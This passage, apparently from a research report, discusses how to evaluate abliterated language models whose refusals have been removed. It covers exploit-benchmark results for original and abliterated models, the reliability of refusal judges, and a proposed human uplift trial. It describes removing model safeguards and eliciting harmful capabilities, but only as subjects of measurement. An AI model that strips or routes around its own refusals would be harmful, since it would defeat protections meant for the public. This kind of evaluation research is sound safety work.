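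Testing more requests doesn't reduce chance differences between training runs. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, chance alone changed compliance by up to nine points, more than the gap between the two invented figures. The researchers would therefore need to train and edit each version several times. They should also take requests from several sources, because the source can reverse the result of a comparison, as it did for Young's two Gemma models.

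*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) shows that a single test can mislead. The study compared two recent models with third-party abliterated versions on tasks that involve demonstrating real software flaws in closed test environments. Each model attempted each task once.

| Model | Test | Tasks | Original succeeded | Abliterated succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 |
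| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only the GLM result on CyberGym is clearly larger than chance would explain, and it would have missed the study's threshold if one task had come out differently. The result was reversed when the same 120 tasks were run through commercial services, with 69 successes for the original GLM model and 56 for the uncensored one. The services used different software and didn't identify their exact model versions, so it is impossible to tell what caused the reversal. Evaluators should record the exact version of every model, including its template for formatting conversations, and repeat important results with different software.

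The same study shows why two judges are useful only if they can make different mistakes. To check whether refusals had caused the original models' failures, Zabihi and Pelaseyed had a judge model read excerpts from 650 runs twice. Both readings found no refusals, but the researchers acknowledge that this agreement is weak evidence. Both readings used the same model and the same excerpts, which left out much of the text, and the sample included no known refusals to test whether the judge could spot one.

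A better check would use two different judge models and include some answers that people have already labelled as refusals. People should also label a random sample of answers from every version, without knowing which version produced each one. Young cites a comparison with human labels in which a phrase search scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and specially trained judge models about 0.81, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement may be lower for edited models, so a judge's record on ordinary models isn't enough to show that it is reliable on edited ones.

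The quality of an answer is harder to judge than whether the model refused. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that keyword scoring caught only 10.5% of mistakes planted in technical answers, while comparison with reference answers caught 50.9%. Experts should therefore mark at least a sample of the answers. Tasks whose results a computer can check, such as repairing code so that it runs, avoid much of this problem.

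### Testing people as well as models

Measuring uplift requires a human trial. No responsible researcher would ask volunteers to carry out a hazardous task, so trials use harmless ones. But an ordinary model rarely refuses a harmless task, so removing its refusals would make no difference to the result.

Another proposal that could solve this problem is to train a model to refuse a harmless subject, such as soap chemistry, and then abliterate a copy. Researchers would randomly divide volunteers, all with internet access, into four groups.

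| Group | Model provided | What a comparison would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | Baseline |
| B | Model trained to refuse the subject | B minus A: help that people get despite the refusals |
| C | The refusing model after abliteration | C minus B: uplift from removing the refusals |
| D | The model before it learned to refuse | D minus C: help lost through any damage to the model |

Group B matters because people can often get around a refusal. If group B does nearly as well as group C, the refusals gave little protection, and removing them added little uplift.

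The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a good model for the rest of the design. They registered their analysis plan before they knew the results, and the people who assessed success did not know which volunteers had used AI. They blocked AI models on the internet-only group's computers. They also recorded progress through 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them, which a record of final success alone would not have shown.

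Cost is a serious obstacle. Four groups as large as those in the laboratory trial would need about 300 people, and that trial's groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit from AI. Computer-based tasks, like those in the study by Zhang and colleagues, would be cheaper but don't test manual skill. Most participants in that study had a science background, and they typically completed one task each.

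Volunteers may also respond to refusals differently from people with harmful aims. A volunteer who knows the task is harmless has no reason to fear drawing attention, and so may argue with the model for longer. But someone with a strong motive may keep trying after a paid volunteer would have given up.
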